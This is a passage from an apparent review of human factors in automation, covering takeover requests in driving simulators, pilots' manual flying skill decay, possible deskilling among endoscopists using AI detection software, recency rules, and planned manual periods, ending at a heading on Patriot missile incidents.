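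About half the drivers in each of these groups had automation for the whole ride. The others received four requests to take over. The automation switched off five seconds after each request and stayed off for 30 seconds, so the driver had to steer. These manual periods came in ordinary situations, such as an empty bend or overtaking a slower car.

After about 13 minutes, every driver received the same emergency takeover request on a curve, with two crashed vehicles 175 metres ahead and 4.8 seconds to collision.

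| Measure in the emergency | Four manual periods, compared with none | Symbols on windscreen, compared with tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Time to put hands on the wheel | No significant difference (p = 0.365) | Shorter (p = 0.041) |
| Time to switch off the automation | Shorter (p = 0.031) | Shorter (p = 0.041) |
| Fastest turn of the wheel | Slower, so less jerky (p = 0.037) | Slower, not quite significant (p = 0.056) |
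| Variation in steering angle | Smaller (p = 0.025) | Smaller (p = 0.043) |

Drivers who had recently steered manually began their manoeuvre earlier and carried it out more smoothly. They did not put their hands on the wheel any sooner, because how soon drivers did so depended on where they were looking. The significant effects were small to medium, each accounting for about 5% of the variation between drivers.

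Dillmann and colleagues also compared each group with the one they expected to do worst, the drivers with a tablet and no manual periods. Only the group with both manual periods and the windscreen display did significantly better. Their median time to switch off the automation was 0.55 seconds shorter, which at 130 km/h is about 20 metres of road, and their steering varied 37% less. Manual periods may still help drivers who are looking at a tablet, because the overall comparisons found a benefit from each measure separately. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference between two groups, since each had only 19 to 25 drivers.

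The evidence is not strong. The experimenters tested four outcomes, and none of the p-values in the table meets the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that is usual for four tests. They recruited 140 people and excluded 52, mostly because of faults in the simulator software. Eight drivers crashed, spread about evenly across the groups, so there is no sign that smoother steering prevented collisions, but eight crashes are too few to settle the question.

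In a five-minute practice drive, all the drivers went through the same four routine takeovers that the manual-period group would meet again later. The drivers with continuous automation were therefore not taking over for the first time when the emergency came. This makes the comparison more useful to a designer, whose operators will have had training. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster if they have already done so once in the same experiment, so without the practice drive the difference between the groups would probably have been larger, and much of it would have come from unfamiliarity.

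The manual-period group had still rehearsed taking over more often and more recently. If people need 15 to 25 seconds to settle after taking the controls, a 30-second manual period ends soon after they have settled. Dillmann's drivers were thus mainly practising the takeover, which may be why they were steadier when they had to do it in a hurry. The study did not test whether 30 seconds of driving improves monitoring, since the car asked for help every time and the drivers never had to spot a failure.

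Repeated requests may also have drawbacks. Dillmann and colleagues warn that drivers who keep receiving requests with no obvious reason may stop taking them seriously. The group that performed best also gave the system the lowest satisfaction rating, 1.09 on a scale from −2 to 2. All the groups were fairly positive, but they were rating their own employer's product.

### Extra workload and doubt about who has control

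An operator who has taken the controls may keep up performance only by working harder. Rowan (2023) looked for this effect in doctoral research at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. In the last of three experiments, 40 people, nearly all serving military personnel, worked for 20 minutes on the newer version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Conditions changed every five minutes, as software took over the steering or gave it back and the other tasks became busier or quieter.

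Pupils widen when people make a mental effort. Rowan compared pupil size over equal periods before and after each change, using periods of 5, 15, 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Pupils were significantly wider after the change for periods of up to 30 seconds, but not for the longer ones. Performance was no different in the 30 seconds after a change than in the 30 seconds before it. Rowan concluded that a change raises workload for up to 30 seconds, and that designers should include this increase when they predict how busy an operator will be.

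Thirty seconds is better read as an upper estimate. Each period starts at the moment of the change, so a strong reaction in the first ten seconds could make the 30-second average significantly higher. Performance did not drop, which is reassuring, but the participants presumably had effort to spare, and an operator who is already stretched may not.

A ten-minute manual period would add at most about a minute of extra load, half a minute at each end. With 15-second cycles, the extra load would be constant, which may be why people rated these cycles as more effortful than longer ones.

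Fifteen of Rowan's 40 participants also did not immediately notice that software had the steering, either at the start or after a switch. The display gave six cues, and the training covered such switches. Rowan had extended it because six people in the previous experiment had misread the steering mode. Rowan attributes the lapses to cues that were not conspicuous enough to pull attention away from the steering task. Designers should therefore test whether operators notice a change of control while they are busy, because they may miss a cue that is obvious to someone looking for it.

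An operator who keeps steering after the automation has taken over wastes some effort. Wrongly believing that the automation still has the task is much worse, because then nobody is in control. Montgomery's students made the fewest mode errors when they did the switching themselves, which is one reason to give the operator an active part in the handover.

### Displays that ease the change

People resume a task faster if the display has let them follow it while software did it. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) tested this at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*. Twenty staff members, two of them licensed pilots, steered a gunsight with a joystick while judging whether approaching targets were hostile or neutral. Software took over the judging whenever the steering became difficult, and the person had to resume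 judging when the steering became easier.

Ballas and colleagues built four versions of the judging display. The targets appeared either as symbols moving on a radar-like map or as rows of a table, and people answered either by touching the target on the screen or by typing on a keypad. The researchers called the map with the touchscreen a direct manipulation interface, meaning that the person acts on a picture of the objects instead of typing commands about them.

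The experimenters then compared the speed of people's first decision after resuming with the speed of their seventh, about a minute later. With the map and touchscreen, the first decision was as quick as the seventh. People who had only the map or only the touchscreen were slow on the first decision and faster by the seventh. People with the table and keypad were slow on both.

With the table and keypad, the difference between the two decisions was small only because people never got faster. A designer comparing displays should look at the time of the first response, not at how much people improve afterwards. Averaged over all decisions, the four displays did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, so a test of ordinary performance would have missed the problem.

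The best display depended on the decision. The table caused less delay on resuming than the map when people only had to confirm what a target's colour already indicated, but the map was better when they had to judge from the target's movement. A clear number may be enough for a simple reading, while diagnosis benefits from a picture of how the situation is developing.

In the first moments after resuming the other task, people who pointed at the touchscreen steered worse than those who used the keypad, although they had been steering throughout. Pointing and steering both require precise hand movements, and Ballas and colleagues think the two interfered with each other. A pilot who is flying by hand should not have to start a pointing task at a handover.

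Morrison and his co-authors in the Navy programme based their interface guideline, that direct manipulation generally eases the return to manual control, on this work. The experiment had only five people per display, and an average of three when 12 of them returned four months later. It found a large effect on one task, and it is unclear whether the effect holds for others. People with the map also said they could tell when the task was about to come back because traffic increased just before. Part of their advantage may have come from this warning, which a designer can give every operator with a countdown.

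### The designer's choices

**Warning time.** Short warnings make people act faster and check less. Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and Bengler gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and Schwarz and colleagues report that the five-second group braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Hands reached the wheel after about 1.5 seconds in one group and 1.8 in the other, so most of the extra time went into deciding what to do. Liang's (2025) review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, likewise concludes that drivers given more time generally take over more slowly but do it better. Designers should therefore not assume that a slow takeover is a bad one.

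People given a long warning may not use it. Schwarz's drivers received three increasingly urgent alerts, ten seconds apart, before each motorway exit. Some took over about 8 seconds after the first alert, but the largest group waited about 22 seconds, until about two seconds after the most urgent alert. They may have spent the wait looking around or finishing a trivia question. Either way, an early alert should tell the operator what to check, as well as that a handover is coming.

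The warning also has to suit slow operators. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, an experiment on non-urgent handovers with 26 drivers, argues against designing around the average or median driver. Schwarz's drivers took 4.13 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04 seconds. If their times followed a normal distribution, one takeover in five would take longer than five seconds and one in twenty longer than about 5.8. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer, so the slowest people will be further behind the average in the situations that slow everyone down.

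Planned manual periods can avoid most of this pressure, because the designer chooses when they start. In the studies above, a warning of at least 30 seconds would have covered every stage up to taking the controls. The operator then needs about another 30 seconds to settle, so the handover should not come just before a turn, a descent or a busy stretch of radio traffic.

**Confirmation.** The automation can release control when a timer runs out or when the operator confirms having taken over. Dillmann's automation switched off five seconds after a routine request whatever the driver was doing, which is acceptable in a simulator. In Schwarz's experiment, the automation kept control until the driver acted, and it would have slowed the car and pulled over if the driver had not responded in time. No driver needed this. When an autopilot returns the steering for practice, there is no reason to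 release it before the pilot confirms.

When one pilot passes the controls to another, they announce it aloud and the other pilot acknowledges. Designers can require the same exchange between pilot and software, but a button press doesn't show that the pilot knows what the aircraft is doing. Asking the pilot to read out the current heading and the automation's mode before the software releases control would take a few seconds more, and would make the pilot check both.

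Handing control back to the automation also needs confirmation. When the system told drivers in Schwarz's study that they could hand back the driving, they took 5.31 seconds on average to do so, excluding those who took more than 20 seconds. The software should keep showing that the operator has the task until the switch has happened, and the operator should check that it has.

A system can hand back control gradually by first asking the operator to watch closely while it continues controlling. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this in a BMW simulator with 32 drivers and a comparison group of 16. When the fully automated mode reached its limits, the system switched to partial automation, which the driver supervised. In two of the six situations, the drivers had to take over completely after only two seconds of watching.

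An intermediate step gets the operator to look around before taking the controls, when people tend to do the reverse. For a planned manual period, it could last 15 to 30 seconds instead of two. But it also adds another mode for the operator to misread, and Rowan blames the growing number of modes for some of the errors in the experiments. One intermediate step, with a clear signal when it ends, is probably as much as a crew can use. The software should keep the whole task until the operator takes over, because sharing a simple task can add to the operator's workload.

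The software should return a task to the operator only after the operator confirms. It should wait if an alarm is active, if the operator is doing something that cannot be put down quickly, or if the last switch was less than about a minute ago, since the operator may still be adjusting. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the UK government's website, applies a similar test to people in self-driving cars, who might be allowed other activities as long as they can still resume control safely when the car prompts them. A pilot halfway through entering a route change fails that test, so the manual period can wait until the pilot has finished.

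## Maintaining flying skill through practice

Every handover adds work and a chance of error, so manual periods must bring enough benefit to justify the handovers. Bainbridge hoped that regular practice would keep operators able to do the task over months and years. Whether this works depends on which skills fade, how quickly, and whether the manual periods exercise them.

### What pilots forget in four months

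Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) summarise the result in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Hand-eye skill, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, survived well if the pilots had learned it thoroughly. Cognitive skill includes remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which ones remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal, and it had deteriorated significantly.

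*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. Flying an instrument approach by hand is a physical task that also demands accuracy, so a pilot who is out of practice might still be able to do it, but less precisely.

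Mengelkoch's pilots did not fly for four months. Airline pilots fly regularly, but software does most of the steering and navigating. They might keep their skills by supervising the software closely and occasionally flying by hand, or they might lose them much as an inactive pilot does.

### Sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed to follow the route, so the pilot only has to carry them out. Only two at least sometimes practised flying on "raw data", using the basic instruments with the flight director off as well.

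The pilots flew an arrival on autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand on raw data. In the two manual conditions, they also flew an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away). Casner and colleagues counted the assignments on which a pilot made at least one significant error. A speed error was significant if it exceeded 10 knots, and an altitude error if it exceeded 300 feet.

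| Error | Autopilot | By hand, flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach, off the runway centreline | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach, off the glide path | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach, speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
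| Missed approach, off course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach, speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach, altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The differences in the arrival and approach were not statistically significant. The difference in speed errors during the missed approach was significant, but Casner and colleagues' text reports more errors with the flight director, while their table shows more with raw data. The table is more plausible, because pilots flying on raw data also had to work the thrust levers themselves. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were largely intact but somewhat rusty.

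The pilots did worse at navigation. Airliners normally navigate with a flight management computer, which follows the whole route automatically. Casner and colleagues had the pilots navigate without it, using radio beacons and paper charts, which none of the 16 had practised with recently. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. Six flew the wrong heading after that point, four failed to set the final approach course, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent that they had read aloud from the chart. Only one of the 16 made none of these errors.

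Casner and colleagues then disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. One made the pilot's own altimeter wrong and another made the pilot's heading indicator wrong, while the other instruments in the cockpit stayed correct. For the third, they blocked the pressure sensors so that every airspeed display was wrong.

| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed displays |
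|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, so these crews would have scored almost perfectly on a detection rate like those in the laboratory experiments. Far fewer dealt with the problem well. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. With the airspeed fault, the pilots set off the stall warning 4.6 times on average, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

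### Where the pilots' thoughts were

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something unrelated. During the hand-eye tests, their thoughts were unrelated 20.0% of the time when they used the autopilot, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw data. Their minds therefore wandered less while they flew by hand, and least when they had to work out the control movements themselves.

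Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). They suggest that pilots who do not follow what the automation is doing lose the skills it replaces, and that active monitoring might preserve those skills.

The correlation with navigation errors is too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. With 16 people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Casner and colleagues measured mind-wandering and errors in the same simulator visit. Pilots who were tired or bored that day would score badly on both, whatever their habits at work.

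Werfelman (2015) points out in *Use It or Lose It* that the study used the same simulator sessions as a companion study by Casner and Schooler, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods. The study is therefore not independent evidence about wandering minds.

A more basic limitation is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. They had no earlier scores or group of pilots who still navigated by radio beacon to compare the results with. The airport was unfamiliar to most of the pilots, and the co-pilot had instructions not to point out mistakes, which would make the exercise harder for anyone. The results show that current airline pilots are poor at unaided navigation and diagnosis. It is reasonable to infer that the pilots were once better and forgot, but much of the support for that inference comes from Mengelkoch.

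### Recent practice and precise flying

Other researchers have found that hand-flying gets less precise without practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Ebbatson (2009) found that flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career hours.

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two groups of pilots who should differ greatly in recent practice. The airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots for the test as part of their duty, so the sample was not limited to confident volunteers, although two volunteers replaced captains who reported sick. The 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and had left flight school nearly 25 years earlier. The 30 short-haul first officers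 had made an average of 16.6 landings and had left flight school about four and a half years earlier.

Each pilot flew a 45-minute night scenario that ended with the autopilot and flight director failing. The pilot then had to land on raw data, following radio guidance to the runway. The licensing standard allows a deviation of one dot on the cockpit scale. Seven captains (25.9%) exceeded this limit at least once, compared with two first officers (6.7%).

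With groups of that size, the difference in failures falls just short of significance (p = 0.07 on an exact test). The difference in average errors is much clearer. The captains strayed about two and a half times as far from the centreline as the first officers, and more than twice as far from the glide path.

Practice is not the only possible explanation, because the captains were also 20 years older and flew a simulated Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the first officers' A320. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) partly separated these factors by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted precision best, and long-haul pilots were less precise. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters more than time since flight school or total experience.

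That design separates the effect of practice from those of rank and age much better, but it doesn't separate it from the effect of the aircraft. Nobody assigned pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul flying differs from short-haul in more than the number of landings. Practice is still the most likely explanation, since Ebbatson's results also support it.

A weaker study, Young, Fanjoy and Suckow's *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills* (2006), found a smaller effect. An instructor rated 110 professional pilots in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Pilots who more often flew raw-data approaches controlled the aircraft more smoothly, but the correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in smoothness between pilots. Young and colleagues compared three measures of experience with five ratings, so a couple of such correlations could appear by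 chance. They found no significant link between raw-data practice and staying within the permitted limits.

Pilots also seem to be poor judges of their own decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but they flew all five below the standard for a US airline transport licence. If an airline relies on pilots to ask for practice when they need it, they will probably ask too late.

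### How far the pilot studies conflict

Casner concluded that hand-eye skills last and Haslbeck that they erode, but their figures are close. On raw data, two of Casner's 16 pilots (13%) went badly off the glide path, compared with eight of the 57 (14%) in Haslbeck's first experiment. One of Casner's pilots (6%) and six of Haslbeck's (11%) went badly off the centreline.

Casner's pilots may even have flown worse than Haslbeck's, because Casner and colleagues counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. On airliner displays that is normally two dots, twice the deviation that Haslbeck counted. With 16 pilots, a single error changes the rate by six percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank the two groups. But neither result supports the claim that airline pilots can reliably hand-fly an approach without practice.

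The studies also differed in what they compared. Casner and colleagues compared hand-flying with navigation and diagnosis, and hand-flying looked good next to a task in which 15 of 16 pilots made errors. Haslbeck compared pilots who practised a lot with those who practised little and found a difference. Casner and colleagues also looked for an effect of recent practice on hand-flying and found none, but they had little chance of finding one because only two of their pilots ever practised on raw data.

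The samples may also have differed. Casner's pilots were paid volunteers, while nearly all of Haslbeck's were on duty. Volunteers are likely to be more confident and perhaps more skilled, which would make hand-eye skill look more durable in Casner's study than it is in the average crew.

Together, the studies suggest that pilots who once learned to hand-fly well keep the basic ability for years but become less precise within weeks or months of flying little. Cognitive skills probably fade further. No study has measured both kinds of skill in the same pilots at different levels of practice, so it is uncertain which declines faster in working crews.

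### Endoscopists who used AI on some days

Colonoscopy provides a test of the same concern in a different kind of task. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

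Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

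The study is relevant to manual periods because the doctors did not use AI all the time. The software switched on or off according to the date, and after its introduction the doctors did 734 examinations with it and 648 without. If the software caused the decline, doing nearly half the examinations unaided did not prevent it.

But the before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall in detection rates, because anything else that changed at the same time would also affect the result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments, and the centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. Detection rates fell most at the centres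 where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell.

The results with AI switched on also raise doubts about deskilling as the whole explanation. Detection in those examinations was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A randomised trial of the same device had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have raised 28.4% to about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software. A heavier workload, a different mix of patients, or a loss of skill or effort that carried over into assisted work could have done so, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

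If AI did contribute, three months is a short time for doctors averaging 27 years' experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. That is closer to complacency than to forgetting, and it might need a different remedy, since more practice does not obviously restore effort.

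### Later studies without a decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
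|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, though a small loss is still possible and the two studies measured different outcomes.

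AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, which makes them a better test of dependence, but they were also learning. Their final phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and improvement over that time could hide a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may be temporary. Budzyń measured their unaided work while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A temporary lapse of that kind would matter for manual periods, because these are designed to fall between long stretches of automation.

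A Japanese study does not fit that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors. Unaided detection kept improving among doctors who had started with high detection rates and stayed about the same among the others. The study was not randomised, and three years of general improvement could again have hidden some loss of skill.

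If the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, the Japanese result is consistent with regular unaided work preserving skill, but also with AI doing no harm in the first place. Only a study with a group that used AI for every examination could distinguish these explanations, and neither Okumura nor Budzyń had such a group.

Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and judged that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. One study found a decline in colonoscopy skill and two found none, so a lasting loss is possible and worth monitoring. These findings are weak support for scheduling manual periods elsewhere.

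### What the rules require

Regulators have long assumed that skill needs recent use, and the clearest form of that assumption is the recency rule. Gan and Gan set out two of the main US rules:

- **Airline pilots** may not serve unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.
- **Nuclear reactor operators** must perform the operator's functions on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of those functions under supervision before resuming. Every licensed operator also takes an annual operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator if necessary.

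The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for airlines worldwide, uses the same minimum of three takeoffs and landings in 90 days. Armed forces generally set minimum numbers of flying hours or sorties for each half-year or year.

Private flying in the United States has different limits, which Casner and colleagues trace to research like Mengelkoch's. A pilot with no passengers can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by looking out of the window. For flying on instruments, the limit is six months. A shorter limit makes sense there because instrument flying relies more on cognitive skill, but Mengelkoch's pilots had already lost a significant amount of skill after four months.

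The airline rule requires very little practice. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90, more than three times the minimum, yet a quarter of them flew outside licensing limits on raw data. The rule also counts takeoffs and landings whether or not the pilot flew the approach by hand, so a pilot can meet it with only a minute or two of manual flying each time.

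The rule for reactor operators is stronger in one respect, because it combines practice with an annual test of whether they can still do the job. But a shift in a steadily running plant is mostly monitoring, so seven such shifts keep an operator familiar with the plant without necessarily providing any practice in controlling it by hand.

Beyond these minimums, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly given advice. In 2013 it cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to build hand-flying into normal flights and training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. A joint government-industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year. The FAA's 2022 guidance on managing the flight path again encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually.

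In 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation followed up on the 2013 advice and found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. An airline that wants to follow the advice should therefore start by counting how often its pilots fly by hand, since flight recorders already log when the autopilot is on.

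Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed indications, and through an instrument departure and arrival. The airspeed exercise covers the fault that brought 15 of Casner's 16 pilots close to a stall. The requirement applies only to simulator training, and the FAA sets no minimum amount of hand-flying on passenger flights.

### Hand-flying on normal flights

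Hand-flying during normal passenger flights is the closest existing practice to the periodic return of control. Its advantages are that pilots can do it often and in real weather and traffic.

How much practice pilots get from hand-flying approaches depends on the route. An airliner on a normal glide path takes about four minutes to descend from 3,000 feet to the runway. If Haslbeck's long-haul captains had flown every approach by hand from that height, they would have had about 14 minutes of practice a month, and the short-haul first officers would have had over an hour. Because of this gap, Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that pilots fly mixed fleets or move between long-haul and short-haul work more often, and that they get training tailored to manual skills.

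Hand-flying in cruise would easily add practice time, but holding a steady heading is not what Haslbeck's captains found difficult. Casner and colleagues think that following a flight director by hand probably does too little to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the display has already interpreted the instruments for the pilot. Their mind-wandering figures are consistent with this. Manual practice should therefore use raw data, at least when traffic and weather allow.

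Pilots often avoid manual flying even when their airline permits it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade report, blames restrictive company policies, too much reliance on simulators and fear of being flagged by flight data monitoring. Airlines use this monitoring to search recorded flights for deviations, and a hand-flown approach is more likely to contain one. Such surveys record opinions and tend to attract pilots who care about the subject. Still, a designer who wants pilots to use manual periods should ensure that a small deviation during one is not held against them.

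Some pilots get practice outside work. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that pilots who have hand-flown light aircraft extensively often show stronger basic skills when they move to automated cockpits. People who fly light aircraft for pleasure may be keener or more talented to begin with, so the finding is weak evidence that the same flying would help other pilots.

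### Simulator sessions

A simulator session can include events that an airline would never create on a passenger flight, such as an engine failure or a blocked airspeed sensor. Pilots can also use it to practice navigating without the flight management computer. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that even simple computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills.

Simulator sessions are rare and may cover the wrong skills. All the pilots in Haslbeck's first experiment had four simulator events a year, yet seven of the 27 captains flew outside the limits. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated on executive decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what they did in the simulator.

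Practising a fault also seems to prepare pilots mainly for that fault. Seven of Casner's pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may rely on a few familiar failures. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but a designer can easily reduce the risk of preparing pilots only for the faults they practise by varying the faults and not announcing them.

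Frequent raw-data approaches are therefore the best way to maintain precise control, and simulators are the only safe way to practise emergencies. Recency rules guarantee minimum exposure, but given the evidence from Haslbeck's captains, airlines should not treat compliance as proof of skill.

### Whether manual periods preserve skill over months

No trial has shown that short manual periods during flight preserve skill over months. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some crews took back control at set intervals, others did not, and both groups took the same tests of unaided flying before and after. Gan and Gan reviewed the colonoscopy study, the pilot studies and the rules, and found nothing that isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided performance. They propose a study to fill the gap and a method for estimating how much skill an organisation must hold in reserve.

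In the closest experiment, which took place on the ground, students with no flying experience learned to plan a flight by hand, calculating headings, times and fuel, and returned every two weeks for about two months. Of the 46 who finished, some always planned by hand, some alternated between hand and software, and some used only software until a final test by hand. Those who had used only software declined the most and reported the highest workload, while those who had always worked by hand did best. The alternating group fell between the two, which suggests that partial practice preserves part of a skill. But these were beginners who had just learned the task, and each practice session covered the whole task. Experienced pilots who take over one task for ten minutes might gain much less.

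The evidence that periods of manual control maintain skill is therefore indirect. Pilots who have flown more recently fly more precisely, and people forget cognitive skills within months if they do not use them. These findings make it likely that enough of the right practice would help, but they do not show how much is enough. The colonoscopy results suggest that doing a task unaided nearly half the time may not keep performance up.

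Designers should plan manual periods differently when the goal is to maintain skill rather than restore monitoring. Ten minutes of steering in cruise may sharpen attention, but it exercises the manual skills that pilots retain best. Cognitive skills need separate practice. The pilot could track the aircraft's position on a chart with the map display off, work out when to start the descent before looking at the computer's answer, or compare instruments on both sides of the cockpit and explain any difference. The flight management computer can keep running while the other pilot checks the result against it, so the crew keeps the protection it provides.

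For cognitive skills, the intervals between such exercises should be shorter than the four months after which Mengelkoch found significant loss, though nobody has established how much shorter. For manual precision, the relevant period seems to be weeks, since Ebbatson found that flying in the preceding weeks affected performance. An airline could start with one raw-data approach and one navigation exercise per pilot each month, then adjust the number after testing whether its pilots are maintaining their standard.

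## When control should not be returned, and what to do instead

An airline can schedule a hand-flown approach for a clear day with little traffic, but military crews often can't choose when to take manual control because the timing depends on the enemy. Some of their tasks are also too fast for anyone to do by hand.

Published advice on adaptive automation is a weak guide to these cases. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to 2023 for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, and they recommend periodically reintroducing manual control to keep pilots engaged. Only 13 of the 2,555 articles they found applied adaptive automation in aviation, and the advice on manual control comes from one of these, a simulated lunar landing by Marquez and Ramirez (2014). In that experiment, people detected automation failures more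 accurately when failures were more frequent, whatever the level of automation. This is a reason to show crews more failures in training, but only weak support for manual periods. Vogl and colleagues also advise shifting work to the automation when a pilot is overloaded, which limits when a task can be returned to the pilot.

### Tasks that leave no time for a person

A manual period can work only if the operator has time to notice an event, decide and act, which missile defence often doesn't allow. Hawley (2017) worked with the US Army's Patriot air defence system as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for people to do directly, so a manual period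 during an attack would leave the defended area undefended.

A designer can detect this problem by planting attacks in a simulator and timing the crew's decisions. The slowest decisions matter most, because if one in twenty comes too late for a useful launch, each incoming missile has at least a 5% chance of getting through. Crews may also meet the deadline by approving whatever the computer proposes. Some of the planted attacks should be false, because a crew that approves launches against them as readily as against real ones is not making the decision.

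### The Patriot incidents of 2003

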